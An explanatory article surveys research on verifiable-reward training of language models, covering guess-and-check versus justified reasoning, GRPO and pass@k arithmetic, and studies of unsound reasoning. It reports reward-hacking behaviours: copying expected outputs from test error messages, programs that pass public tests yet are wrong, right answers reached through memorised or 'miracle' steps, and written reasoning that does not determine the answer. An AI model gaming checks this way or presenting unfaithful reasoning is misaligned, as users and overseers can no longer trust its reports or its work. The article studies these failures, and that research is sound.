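# Guess-and-check strategies in models trained on checkable tasks, and what happens when no checker is available

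## Background on checkable rewards and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks that a computer program, instead of a person, scores, usually by marking each attempt right or wrong. Developers use it mainly for mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks that come with tests. A checker is any procedure that judges an answer, whether by comparing a number with an answer key or by running a test suite. Over many rounds of training, the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of attempt the checker accepts.

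A model can pass a checker by reasoning its way to a justified answer, meaning one whose supporting argument or evidence would convince a competent reader who had no checker. It can also guess and check, which means submitting an answer without sufficient grounds and relying on the checker to accept it or prompt another try. Both approaches earn the same score if the final answer is right.

A coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) might have to fix a program that crashes on empty input. It adds code to handle that case and runs the project's tests. One fails, so it changes a line and runs them again. They all pass, and the agent submits its patch. It may never have worked out why the first version was wrong, but this does little harm as long as the tests cover the behaviour that matters.

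*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates situations in which an agent cannot use the tests. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes repair tasks that an agent could normally solve and breaks something in the environment. In one example, the agent adds a guard for empty input, but the test files are unreadable. The patch may be as good as it would have been with readable tests, but the agent can't check it in the usual way. It has to decide on some other basis whether it is finished, and it still has to tell the user something about the state of the work. Under the benchmark's criteria, the appropriate ending is to keep the patch and report that verification is incomplete.

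If the tests are removed, an agent that understands the function well enough to predict what its patch will do still has that reason to trust the patch, but an agent that relied on the tests to decide when it was done can no longer tell when to stop. This raises the questions of whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models to submit and revise answers instead of reasoning to one they can justify, and how the resulting models decide they are done when no checker is available.

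### How the training works

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an openly documented family of models. The usual method then was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as scores. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function but kept the overall objective and the penalty on drifting too far from the starting model.

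Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, divides the training loop into six stages. For present purposes they come down to four:

1. The training software draws a prompt, say a mathematics problem.
2. The model writes a group of complete attempts, commonly 8 or 16.
3. The checker gives each attempt a score, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the attempts that scored well become more probable and the others less so. The adjusted model then writes the next batch of attempts.

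In the basic form of the method, each attempt in step 2 starts from the bare prompt and does not depend on whether earlier attempts failed, so the repetition is not retrying. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the repeated answers as measurements of how uncertain the model currently is about the prompt. A model can go through a lot of this training without ever revising an answer in response to a checker's verdict.

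Step 4 needs a rule for turning scores into adjustments, and the most common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each attempt's score with the average for its group to calculate a number called the advantage, which is positive for attempts above the average and negative for those below it. The update makes the text of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected score, which, as Verma notes, roughly doubles the memory a run needs. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. The average also corrects for difficulty, since every attempt in the group answers the same question.

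GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the scores still came from a learned reward model. The formula carries over unchanged to a program that returns 1 or 0. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$, in a group with mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8$, or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt in eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare.

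The update applies an attempt's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, and the formula has no term for how the attempt reached its answer. A false step in a correct attempt therefore gets the same +1.73 as the rest of the attempt.

GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which the attempts are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such groups are common. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no success. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong, using measured solve rates on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems. GRPO therefore learns only from problems the model currently solves on some attempts and fails on others.

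Researchers disagree about whether to divide by $\sigma$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. One variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division for this reason. Another, DAPO, keeps it and discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. Bay and Yearick show that with right-or-wrong rewards, other things equal, an evenly split group produces the largest update with or without the division, but the division narrows the gap between evenly split and lopsided groups. All of these variants use only the checker's score, so the choice among them doesn't affect the question of justification.

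### What the model learns from the checker, and when

The checker described so far is a reward-only checker. It scores finished work, and training uses its verdict to update the model's weights, but the model cannot consult it during the attempt. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building coding tasks from existing source code, is an example. The agent receives a task statement and a codebase, but the system brings the tests into its environment only at grading, when they return a single pass or fail.

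The alternative is in-episode feedback, where the model sees the results before its final submission and can use them to revise. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and influential version for competitive programming. The model writes a program, and the system runs it on a set of public tests. If any fail, the results and error messages go into the conversation, and the model writes another program, up to three in all. Once the public tests pass or the turns run out, the system runs a further set of hidden tests (called "private" in the paper). The reward is +1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, with a small penalty along the way for replies that are not valid code.

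Gehring and colleagues give two reasons for using two sets of tests. First, if the tests that give the model feedback were also the only ones used to score its work, the model could copy the expected outputs from the error messages into its next program and pass without solving the problem. Second, running a full test suite after every attempt takes a lot of computation, so a small public set keeps the loop fast.

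In this design, the environment ends the episode, so the model never decides that it has finished. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) formally defines the same kind of task, and there too the episode ends when a program passes all the public tests or the turns run out.

Feedback can contain much less information than a list of failed tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent repairing software sees what happened when one selected test ran, but not the test's source code, and can revise over at most five rounds. In the mathematics part of *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), the model finds out only whether its previous answer was correct. The checker is therefore an oracle, meaning that its verdicts are correct and the model can consult it while working. After a bare "wrong", the model has reason to guess again but no hint about where the error lies.

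| Set-up | What the model sees while working | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *CodeMidas* | Nothing from the tests that will grade it | Hidden tests, pass or fail |
| Gehring and colleagues, *RLEF* | Results of the public tests | Public and hidden tests together |
| *ExecCritic* | The result of one test, without its source | That test and the official evaluation, on a graded scale |
| *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (coding) | Failures on the public tests | Public tests only; hidden tests enter only when the researchers measure accuracy |

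One developer may use both arrangements in the same training run. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes isolated programming problems scored by hidden tests, alongside repository tasks in which the model inspects logs, runs tests and edits files before it submits a patch. Knowing that a model was trained with RLVR is therefore not enough to tell whether it has practised revising its work against a checker. Even when the checker only provides a reward, an agent with a command line can get feedback by writing and running its own tests.

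A patch can pass a test suite and still be wrong. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls coding particularly well suited to reinforcement learning because software can run and score candidate solutions at scale, but it also warns that tests may overlook behaviour the task requires. Hidden tests make it harder to tailor an answer to known cases, though they can have gaps too.

### Counting attempts

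Because these methods involve repeated attempts, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Researchers usually report pass@1, the probability that one attempt is correct, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is. The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex. Draw $n$ attempts at a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. Then compute the following, and average it over problems:

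$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, are all failures. With the same eight attempts as before, two of them right, pass@1 comes to 0.25 and pass@4 to $1 - 15/70$, about 0.79. A tempting shortcut is to put the measured 0.25 into $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4$, which gives 0.68. The Codex paper shows that this shortcut underestimates pass@k consistently, which is why the longer formula exists. (Eight attempts are too few for a stable estimate in practice.)

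The formula assumes independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises people who count each test case in a single submission as a separate attempt when they use it. Revision also breaks the assumption, because a second program written after reading the first one's errors depends on the first. Gehring and colleagues therefore count every turn as a sample when they compare revision with fresh attempts, so three rounds of revision are compared with three independent programs.

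Pass@k assumes that a correct answer can be identified among the attempts. A pass@4 of 0.79 means that the four attempts probably include a correct answer. A user with a reliable checker can pick it out, so 0.79 is a fair description of what the system can deliver. Without a checker, a user who picks one of the four at random is back to a 0.25 chance of being right.

### Why submitting and revising is often sound

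Running the tests is still reasonable, and human programmers do it all the time. Gehring and colleagues argue that feedback can reveal facts that would be cumbersome to put in the instructions and that a model could not discover by reasoning beforehand, such as which libraries are installed or how the hardware behaves. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software projects while putting questions to a simulated user, tests the value of feedback more cleanly. It compared a setting in which agents received example cases as ready-to-run files with one in which they could obtain the same cases only by asking. Being able to run the checks could improve correctness even when the agents had recovered no more of the requirements.

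Nearly all coding agents follow this practice. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,745 published records of agents repairing software and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. They also had agents attempt 200 repair tasks with and without the ability to run the project's code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64% of the tasks when it could run the code without restriction and 63% when it could not run it. Across the study's two commercial agents, the gap was 1.25 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

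That result is a reason to hesitate before treating every test run as a sign of guessing. In more than half of the commercial agents' cases, a single edit was enough, so much of the testing probably confirmed a patch that was already correct. But these figures are averages over one family of bug-fixing tasks, and they measure how often the patch was correct, not whether the agent could tell its correct patches from its incorrect ones with nothing to run. A programmer who reasons first and then runs the tests can have the same solve rate as one who keeps editing until the tests pass. The difference shows only when the tests are missing or don't cover the case at hand.

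## When retrying pays better than reasoning

Take a task with an oracle and let the model submit up to $k$ times. If each guess is right with probability $p$, however the others turned out, then all $k$ guesses fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a quick guess is right 30% of the time. Eight guesses all fail with probability $0.7^8$, about 0.06, so at least one succeeds about 94% of the time. Suppose also that a careful attempt, in which the model works the problem through, is right 80% of the time but uses as much compute as all eight guesses. Guessing is then more likely to succeed for the same compute. Five guesses are already enough to beat the careful attempt, with an 83% chance of success, and a model that stops at its first correct guess uses only about 3.1 of the eight guesses on average.

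Without the oracle, the guesser has no way to tell whether its first answer is right, so it submits that answer and succeeds 30% of the time. The careful attempt still succeeds 80% of the time, so it is now the better strategy. Most of the guesser's 94% success rate came from using the oracle to check each answer. Training that rewards success within eight tries on a fixed budget therefore favours the strategy that does worse without an oracle.

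This result depends on the fixed budget. If the model can make eight submissions of any length, eight careful attempts succeed almost every time, and reasoning still beats guessing. But its lead is less than 6 percentage points, compared with 50 when the model gets only one submission. Allowing retries without limiting their total length therefore removes most of the incentive to reason, though it doesn't reverse it.

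The derivative of the formula, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, shows how much a small improvement in $p$ adds to the chance of success within $k$ tries. With one try, the derivative is always 1. With eight tries, it is about 0.66 at $p = 0.3$ and about 0.0001 at $p = 0.8$, so a model that is already right 80% of the time gains almost nothing by becoming more reliable. *RSPO* (2025), a method for training on this kind of objective, gives a similar example in which a model with a 50% success rate fails all ten tries less than once in a thousand, making further improvement redundant.

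### What one scored submission rewards

With a reward-only checker and a single submission, a strategy's expected reward is its accuracy, which is 0.3 for guessing and 0.8 for careful reasoning. If a model guesses on half its attempts at a problem and reasons carefully on the other half, its average reward is 0.55. Guesses score 0.25 below that on average and careful attempts score 0.25 above it, so GRPO makes careful reasoning more common. The same happens whenever reasoning raises accuracy. If guessing is just as accurate, training doesn't push the model toward either strategy.

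A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by reasoning. In the half-and-half model, guesses make up about 27% of the correct attempts, and the update reinforces them as strongly as the rest. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a flawed solution with the correct answer gets a positive reward, while a sound solution with a wrong final answer gets a negative one.

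Rewarding a model for succeeding within several tries weakens the pressure to get the first attempt right. A checker used only for reward keeps that pressure but does not assess the justification for an answer. A model trained with feedback during the episode can end up with both faults, since its final score usually depends only on whether its last answer passed.

### When the formula misleads

The example made eight guesses cost the same as one careful attempt. If a guess costs a quarter as much as a careful attempt, instead of an eighth, the budget covers only four guesses. Those succeed 76% of the time, and reasoning wins. The cost of checking each guess counts against guessing too. (Some training methods deliberately charge the model for each attempt.)

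The formula also treats every retry as independent, but a model told only that its answer is wrong can rule that answer out. On a question with four options, four random guesses succeed 68% of the time if repeats are allowed and always succeed if they are not.

An error message can help much more. If $p_i$ is the chance that try $i$ succeeds after the earlier ones have failed, the success rate becomes

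$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

If a model makes three fresh guesses, each with a 0.3 chance of being correct, at least one will be correct 66% of the time. If error messages raise the chance to 0.5 on the second try and 0.7 on the third, the chance of success within three tries is about 90%. Revision can also do worse than starting again. A model that keeps patching a mistaken approach might have only a 0.1 chance on each later try, so its chance of success within three tries would be 43%.

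In the 90% case, the model uses the checker as a source of evidence about the problem, so not every revision should be counted as another guess. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a metric, PASS@(k,T), to measure the two effects separately. It counts success over $k$ sampled attempts with up to $T$ rounds of interaction in each, so researchers can compare the gain from doubling the samples with the gain from one more round. With no interaction, the metric reduces to ordinary pass@k.

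Independence is probably the assumption that fails most badly in practice, because a model's accuracy varies between problems. Suppose a model with 30% overall accuracy solves half the problems 60% of the time and the other half never. Eight tries then succeed on only about 50% of problems, compared with 94% if every try had an independent 30% chance. After one wrong answer, the problem is more likely to be one the model never solves, so the chance that the second try succeeds drops from 30% to about 17%.

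*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting a model's average accuracy into the formula gives an upper limit on pass@k, and the true figure can be much lower. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B solved 26.2% of a set of competitive programming problems on one attempt after ordinary reinforcement learning. The formula would predict about 95% with ten attempts, but the measured figure was 35.1%, and a hundred attempts raised it only to 39.8%. On problems like these, a model that guesses until something passes would mostly repeat its failures.

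Even when attempts at a single problem are independent, many can be wasted on the same idea. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, consider a model with five approaches to a problem. Five independent attempts cover all five at most 3.84% of the time, when the approaches are equally likely. In that case, if only one approach works, five attempts miss it about a third of the time.

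Ordinary RLVR can make this repetition worse. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), it can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large $k$, so the trained model solves fewer problems than its starting model when both get many attempts. The paper's proposed explanation is that training samples only a few attempts per problem, so when correct approaches are rare, it may commit the model to a wrong approach before a correct one turns up.

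*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues from the retry formula that a problem the model solves about once in eight attempts is already almost certain to be solved within 256. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives. Training with a reward-only checker therefore improves the first attempt partly by making later ones less useful.

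### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Several groups have tried to avoid this narrowing by scoring a set of attempts by its best member. The idea is older than its use in language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces it to ReMax, a reinforcement learning objective that researchers first optimised in a simulator they could reset between trials. The objective is called pass@k when an exact checker picks the best attempt, and best-of-N, the broader term, when the verifier picking it may be mistaken.

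In this kind of training, the model still isn't told whether its attempts are correct while it works. The experiments therefore isolate one part of the incentive, the effect of rewarding a set of attempts according to its best one, and don't directly test whether models learn to revise their answers.

Tang and colleagues credit each attempt with the amount the group's best score would drop without it. If exactly one attempt in eight is right, it gets full credit. If two or more are right, removing any one of them changes nothing, so none gets credit. When a model solves a problem 80% of the time, fewer than one in ten thousand groups of eight contain exactly one success, so the problem provides almost no training signal under this rule.

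Chen and colleagues use a smoother rule. They consider every subset of $k$ attempts, count a subset as successful if it contains a right answer, and calculate each attempt's advantage from the subsets it belongs to. With eight attempts, two of them right, and $k = 4$, a right attempt gets an advantage of about +0.52 and a wrong one about −0.17. Ordinary GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58 for the same group, so the signs match but the subset rule's advantages are less than a third as large. Once five of the eight are right, every subset of four contains a success, so all the advantages are zero and training stops improving the first attempt on that problem. Under GRPO, training would continue to improve it until all eight were right.

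The weakened incentive also shows up in which problems receive the most training. With 32 attempts per problem, Chen and colleagues find that ordinary training updates the model most on problems it solves half the time, whereas pass@8 training updates it most on those it solves a quarter of the time. In their maze experiments, a model trained on pass@k also learned to give more varied answers when it was unsure, which is sensible if a checker will pick out the right one.

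### What happened to first-attempt accuracy

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, developed a version that works for any $k$ up to the number of attempts in the group, and tested it on mathematics, coding and abstract puzzles. The table shows some of their results alongside those of other groups. MATH contains competition mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-1 contains grid puzzles, and Walder and Karkhanis used an easy subset of them. "Ordinary training" means training on the success of single attempts.

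| Study | Model and task | Baseline | One attempt (%), baseline → pass@k training | Several attempts (%), baseline → pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, competitive programming | Ordinary training | 26.2 → 20.6 | 35.1 → 41.7 (ten) |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma 2 9B, MATH | Ordinary training | 22.2 → 20.7 | 37.1 → 42.6 (eight) |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Llama 3.1 8B, coding | Ordinary training | 67.4 → 63.6 | 71.1 → 76.8 (eight) |
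| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | Ordinary training | 2.0 → 26.7 | 8.2 → 44.5 (sixteen) |
| Barakat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | Same model before this training | 70.1 → 67.7 | 83.8 → 85.5 (eight) |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, logic and number puzzles | Ordinary training | 12.9 → 17.9 | 21.3 → 29.8 (pass@k) |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, same puzzles | Ordinary training | 45.2 → 44.5 | 56.0 → 57.4 (pass@k) |

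Success over several attempts rose in all seven rows, but first-attempt accuracy fell in five of them, by between less than one point and almost six. This drop doesn't show that the model reasons less, because first-attempt accuracy measures only how often its first answer is right.

When pass@k training is compared with ordinary training, its lower first-attempt accuracy could reflect a weaker push towards single-attempt success. That can't explain the result from Barakat and colleagues, whose model became worse at first attempts than it was before training. They show that pass@k training on any one problem never pushes down first-attempt accuracy on that problem. The loss occurs because many problems share one set of weights. Pass@k training puts the most emphasis on problems the model rarely solves, and changes that help with those can harm its performance on problems it already handles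 well.

To test this explanation, they tracked the cosine of the angle between the two training directions, which is positive when the directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. It fell from about +0.03 at the start of the run to −0.25 after 500 steps, and first-attempt accuracy fell over the same period.

The largest exception is ARC-AGI-1, where rewarding sets of attempts raised first-attempt accuracy from 2% to nearly 27%. Walder and Karkhanis report that ordinary training had stalled on these puzzles, and suggest that the pass@k objective overcame the stall by encouraging exploration. A model that hardly ever succeeds has little first-attempt accuracy to lose, and any correct solutions it finds give it something to learn from.

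This suggests using the pass@k objective early and dropping it later. Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k = 8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k = 1$. The final model did better on multiple attempts than one trained with $k = 1$ throughout, and did no worse on the first attempt. Chen and colleagues also followed pass@k training with ordinary training, and first-attempt accuracy reached 30.8% for their 7B model and 46.8% for their 32B model, higher than either kind of training achieved alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra training in the second stage. Still, both results indicate that rewarding retries for a while need not harm a model's first attempt if training later returns to the single-attempt objective.

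Mahajan and colleagues do the opposite and build the retries into the model. They train five adapters (small sets of extra weights on a shared model) and draw one answer from each. On Sudoku puzzles this raised the five-attempt success rate from 74.2% to 80.3%. But in 44% of cases exactly one of the five adapters solved the puzzle, and in only 6% all five did. When only one adapter was right, a user without a checker who picked an adapter at random would have a one-in-five chance of getting the right answer.

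In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on MATH so that a learned verifier would choose well among 32 of its answers. Accuracy after the verifier's choice rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-attempt accuracy also rose, from 22% to 26%. The researchers attribute the improvement to wider exploration during training, but the fallible verifier may also have contributed. Unlike an oracle, which always selects a right answer if there is one, a learned verifier can select a wrong one, and each additional wrong answer gives it another chance to do so.

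## What rewarding only the final answer does to justification

Suppose a model has to find how many positive integers $x$ satisfy $2^x = x^2$. It tries 1 to 6, finds that the two sides are equal only at 2 and 4 and that $2^x$ is larger at 5 and 6, and answers that there are two. The answer is right, but checking six cases doesn't prove that there are no larger solutions. Proving that takes one more step. If $2^x > x^2$ for some integer $x \geq 5$, then $2^{x+1} > 2x^2 > (x+1)^2$, so the inequality also holds for $x+1$. It holds at 5, since $32 > 25$, and therefore at every larger integer.

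If the problem asks for real numbers instead of positive integers, a model that tests whole numbers finds the same two solutions, answers 2 again, and is wrong. At $x=-1$ the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1, while at $x=0$ they are 1 and 0, so the two curves must cross in between. They do so at about −0.77, which makes three solutions. A proof that there are only two would have to cover negative numbers, so attempting one would have exposed the mistake.

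On the integer question, an answer checker gives the six cases and the proof the same mark, and GRPO then gives them the same positive advantage. The shortcut loses marks only if training also includes problems like the real-number version, on which it fails. How far answer-only rewards support justification therefore depends largely on how often unjustified answers turn out right in the training problems. (The reward also ignores how sure the model claims to be, which creates a separate problem for its confidence after RLVR.)

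The format of the question matters too. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) uses the term "spurious rewards" for rewards that a model earns by picking the right option after flawed reasoning, and notes that they are easier to earn when there are only a few possible answers. Adding wrong options helps, but not if they are so weak that a model can eliminate them without understanding the problem.

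In programming, an unjustified answer can earn the reward even when it is wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had Qwen3-4B write programs for three benchmarks and compared the public test results with whether each program was actually correct. Between 21% and 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Rewarding every pass would reinforce these wrong programs along with the correct ones.

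### How often right answers have unsound arguments

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IneqMath to measure how often models reach right answers without sound arguments. The researchers commissioned its 200 test problems on inequalities from medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, so that the problems would not be in models' training data. Each problem has a short answer that a program can check. About half ask for the best constant, such as the largest $C$ for which $a+b \geq C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$ (it is 2). The others ask which relation holds between two expressions.

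Five language-model judges then assess each solution. One compares the final answer with the correct one. The other four check the steps for particular faults: generalising from a few examples, leaving a logical gap, replacing exact values with approximations, and miscalculating. A solution counts towards "overall accuracy" only if it passes all five. Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models and asked each for clear, rigorous steps, not just an answer.

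| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer and no fault found (%) | Share of right answers with no fault found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 24 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 3.0 | 8 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 57 |

Grok 3 mini got far more right answers than o3, but o3 produced more than three times as many acceptable solutions. Across the 24 models in the main results, average accuracy fell from 43% to 5% when the steps were graded as well as the final answer. On average, 85% of a model's solutions had a logical gap, and about 60% generalised from a few examples, as the model did with $2^x = x^2$.

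Mistakes by the judges probably don't explain a gap this large. On solutions that people had labelled, the judges for examples, gaps and approximations agreed with the human verdict 91% to 96% of the time. The arithmetic judge agreed only 71% of the time, but it rejected few solutions in the main test. A cap of 10,000 tokens on each response did distort some results. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7% of the answers right under the cap, but its overall accuracy was 43% in a separate experiment on 40 of the problems. Allowing longer responses didn't improve o1's overall accuracy, which stayed at 8%, and o3's levelled off at around 31%.

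IneqMath compares finished models from different companies, so it can't isolate the effect of RLVR. GPT-4o is a general chat model, and its right answers were as rarely backed by sound reasoning as Grok 3 mini's, so models evidently had this weakness without specialised reasoning training. The benchmark does show that a large gain in right answers can come with hardly any gain in soundly reasoned ones.

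Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, get closer to the effect of training by studying a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained on final answers alone. Four annotators went through solutions that had the right answer but unsound reasoning, and sorted the faults into six kinds:

- The model ignores a condition that an operation needs, for instance dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero (34 cases).
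- A wrong method happens to give the right number, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 (22).
- The model infers a general rule from a few examples (21).
- The right result appears suddenly after steps that don't lead to it, which Mang and colleagues call a "miracle step" (21).
- The model adds an assumption that happens to fit, such as taking a triangle to be equilateral (18).
- The model makes an error that doesn't affect the final answer (15).

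The researchers suspected that when the model wrote miracle steps, it already had the answer from somewhere else. To test this, they made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. One of the four benchmarks was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The right answer turned up for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of those with other faults. Mang and colleagues think the model had memorised many of these answers before reinforcement learning began, though they don't claim that memory explains every case. An answer checker gives the same reward whether the model recalls an answer or derives it, so training on such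 problems would strengthen the habit of recalling answers.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

Most of the models in IneqMath date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and later evidence is more encouraging. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, 15 tasks in which models write, check and repair logical proofs. The proofs use a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks every step, so the scores don't depend on a model's judgment. The problems are abstract and need no mathematical knowledge, which leaves little for a model to recall.

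On ProofGrid, models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. The gap was smaller for the best and largest models, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute to less reliance on superficial patterns. In an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues (2024), the gap instead grew with model size. Models' answers to multi-step factual questions were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning was. The two studies used different tasks and models from different generations, so both may be right. A bigger model can recall more facts without reasoning, which would widen the gap on factual questions, but recall helps little on ProofGrid.

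Mang and colleagues also tested leading models on 32 questions for which their own small model had produced right answers but never a sound solution. They judged the solutions unsound for 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%). These questions invite shortcuts, so the rates should be lower on ordinary problems. Still, GPT-5 did far better than o1 and DeepSeek R1 did when Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) tested them on shortlisted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only 12.5% of o1's right answers came with a fully correct solution, and none of DeepSeek R1's did.

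Final-answer scores remain a poor guide to how well a model writes proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that o4-mini had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, yet completed only 6% of the proofs in one of their harder tasks, against 22% for o3. They also found that models often write proofs containing inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation. Answer-only training provides little incentive for models to catch such errors in their own work when the errors don't change the answer.

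None of this establishes that RLVR closed the gap for the strongest models. Developers change a model's size, training data and reward from one generation to the next, and any of these changes could have helped.

### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model might settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that has no effect on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by tracking two measures during RLVR. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider could get the answer from the reasoning alone.

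To calculate CIR, the researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and force the model to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model then gives to the answer it originally reached, and $p_T$ the probability it gives with the full reasoning in place. The score averages the distance between the two over every possible cut:

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

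JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. "Bernoulli" means that there are only two outcomes, here giving that answer or not. Suppose a model ends up 90% likely to give its answer. If the probability was 90% before the model wrote anything and stayed there, CIR is 0. If the probability stayed at 10% for the first three quarters of the reasoning and then jumped to 90%, each cut in that stretch contributes about 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms) and CIR is about 0.40.

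SR uses a second model, GPT-4o mini, as a verifier. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning $t$, which leaves $t'$. They then ask the verifier to follow $t'$ to an answer, once with the question $q$ in view and once without it:

$$\text{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(t')=\hat{y}(q,t')\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the verifier's answer, and the score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A match means the reasoning contains enough information to reach an answer without the question. Yu and colleagues call this a lenient test because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

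Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. The small-case solution to $2^x = x^2$ could do well on both, because the model gets its answer by testing 1 to 6 and counting the matches, and a reader could recover the answer from those tests. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because reasoning can't justify an answer if the answer doesn't depend on it or if nobody can follow it to an answer.

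Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles that includes geometry, matrix rotation and word sorting. They chose tasks on which the model had some initial success but room to improve. CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had more or less chosen its answer before it began to reason. On a matrix manipulation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, and by the end its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt.

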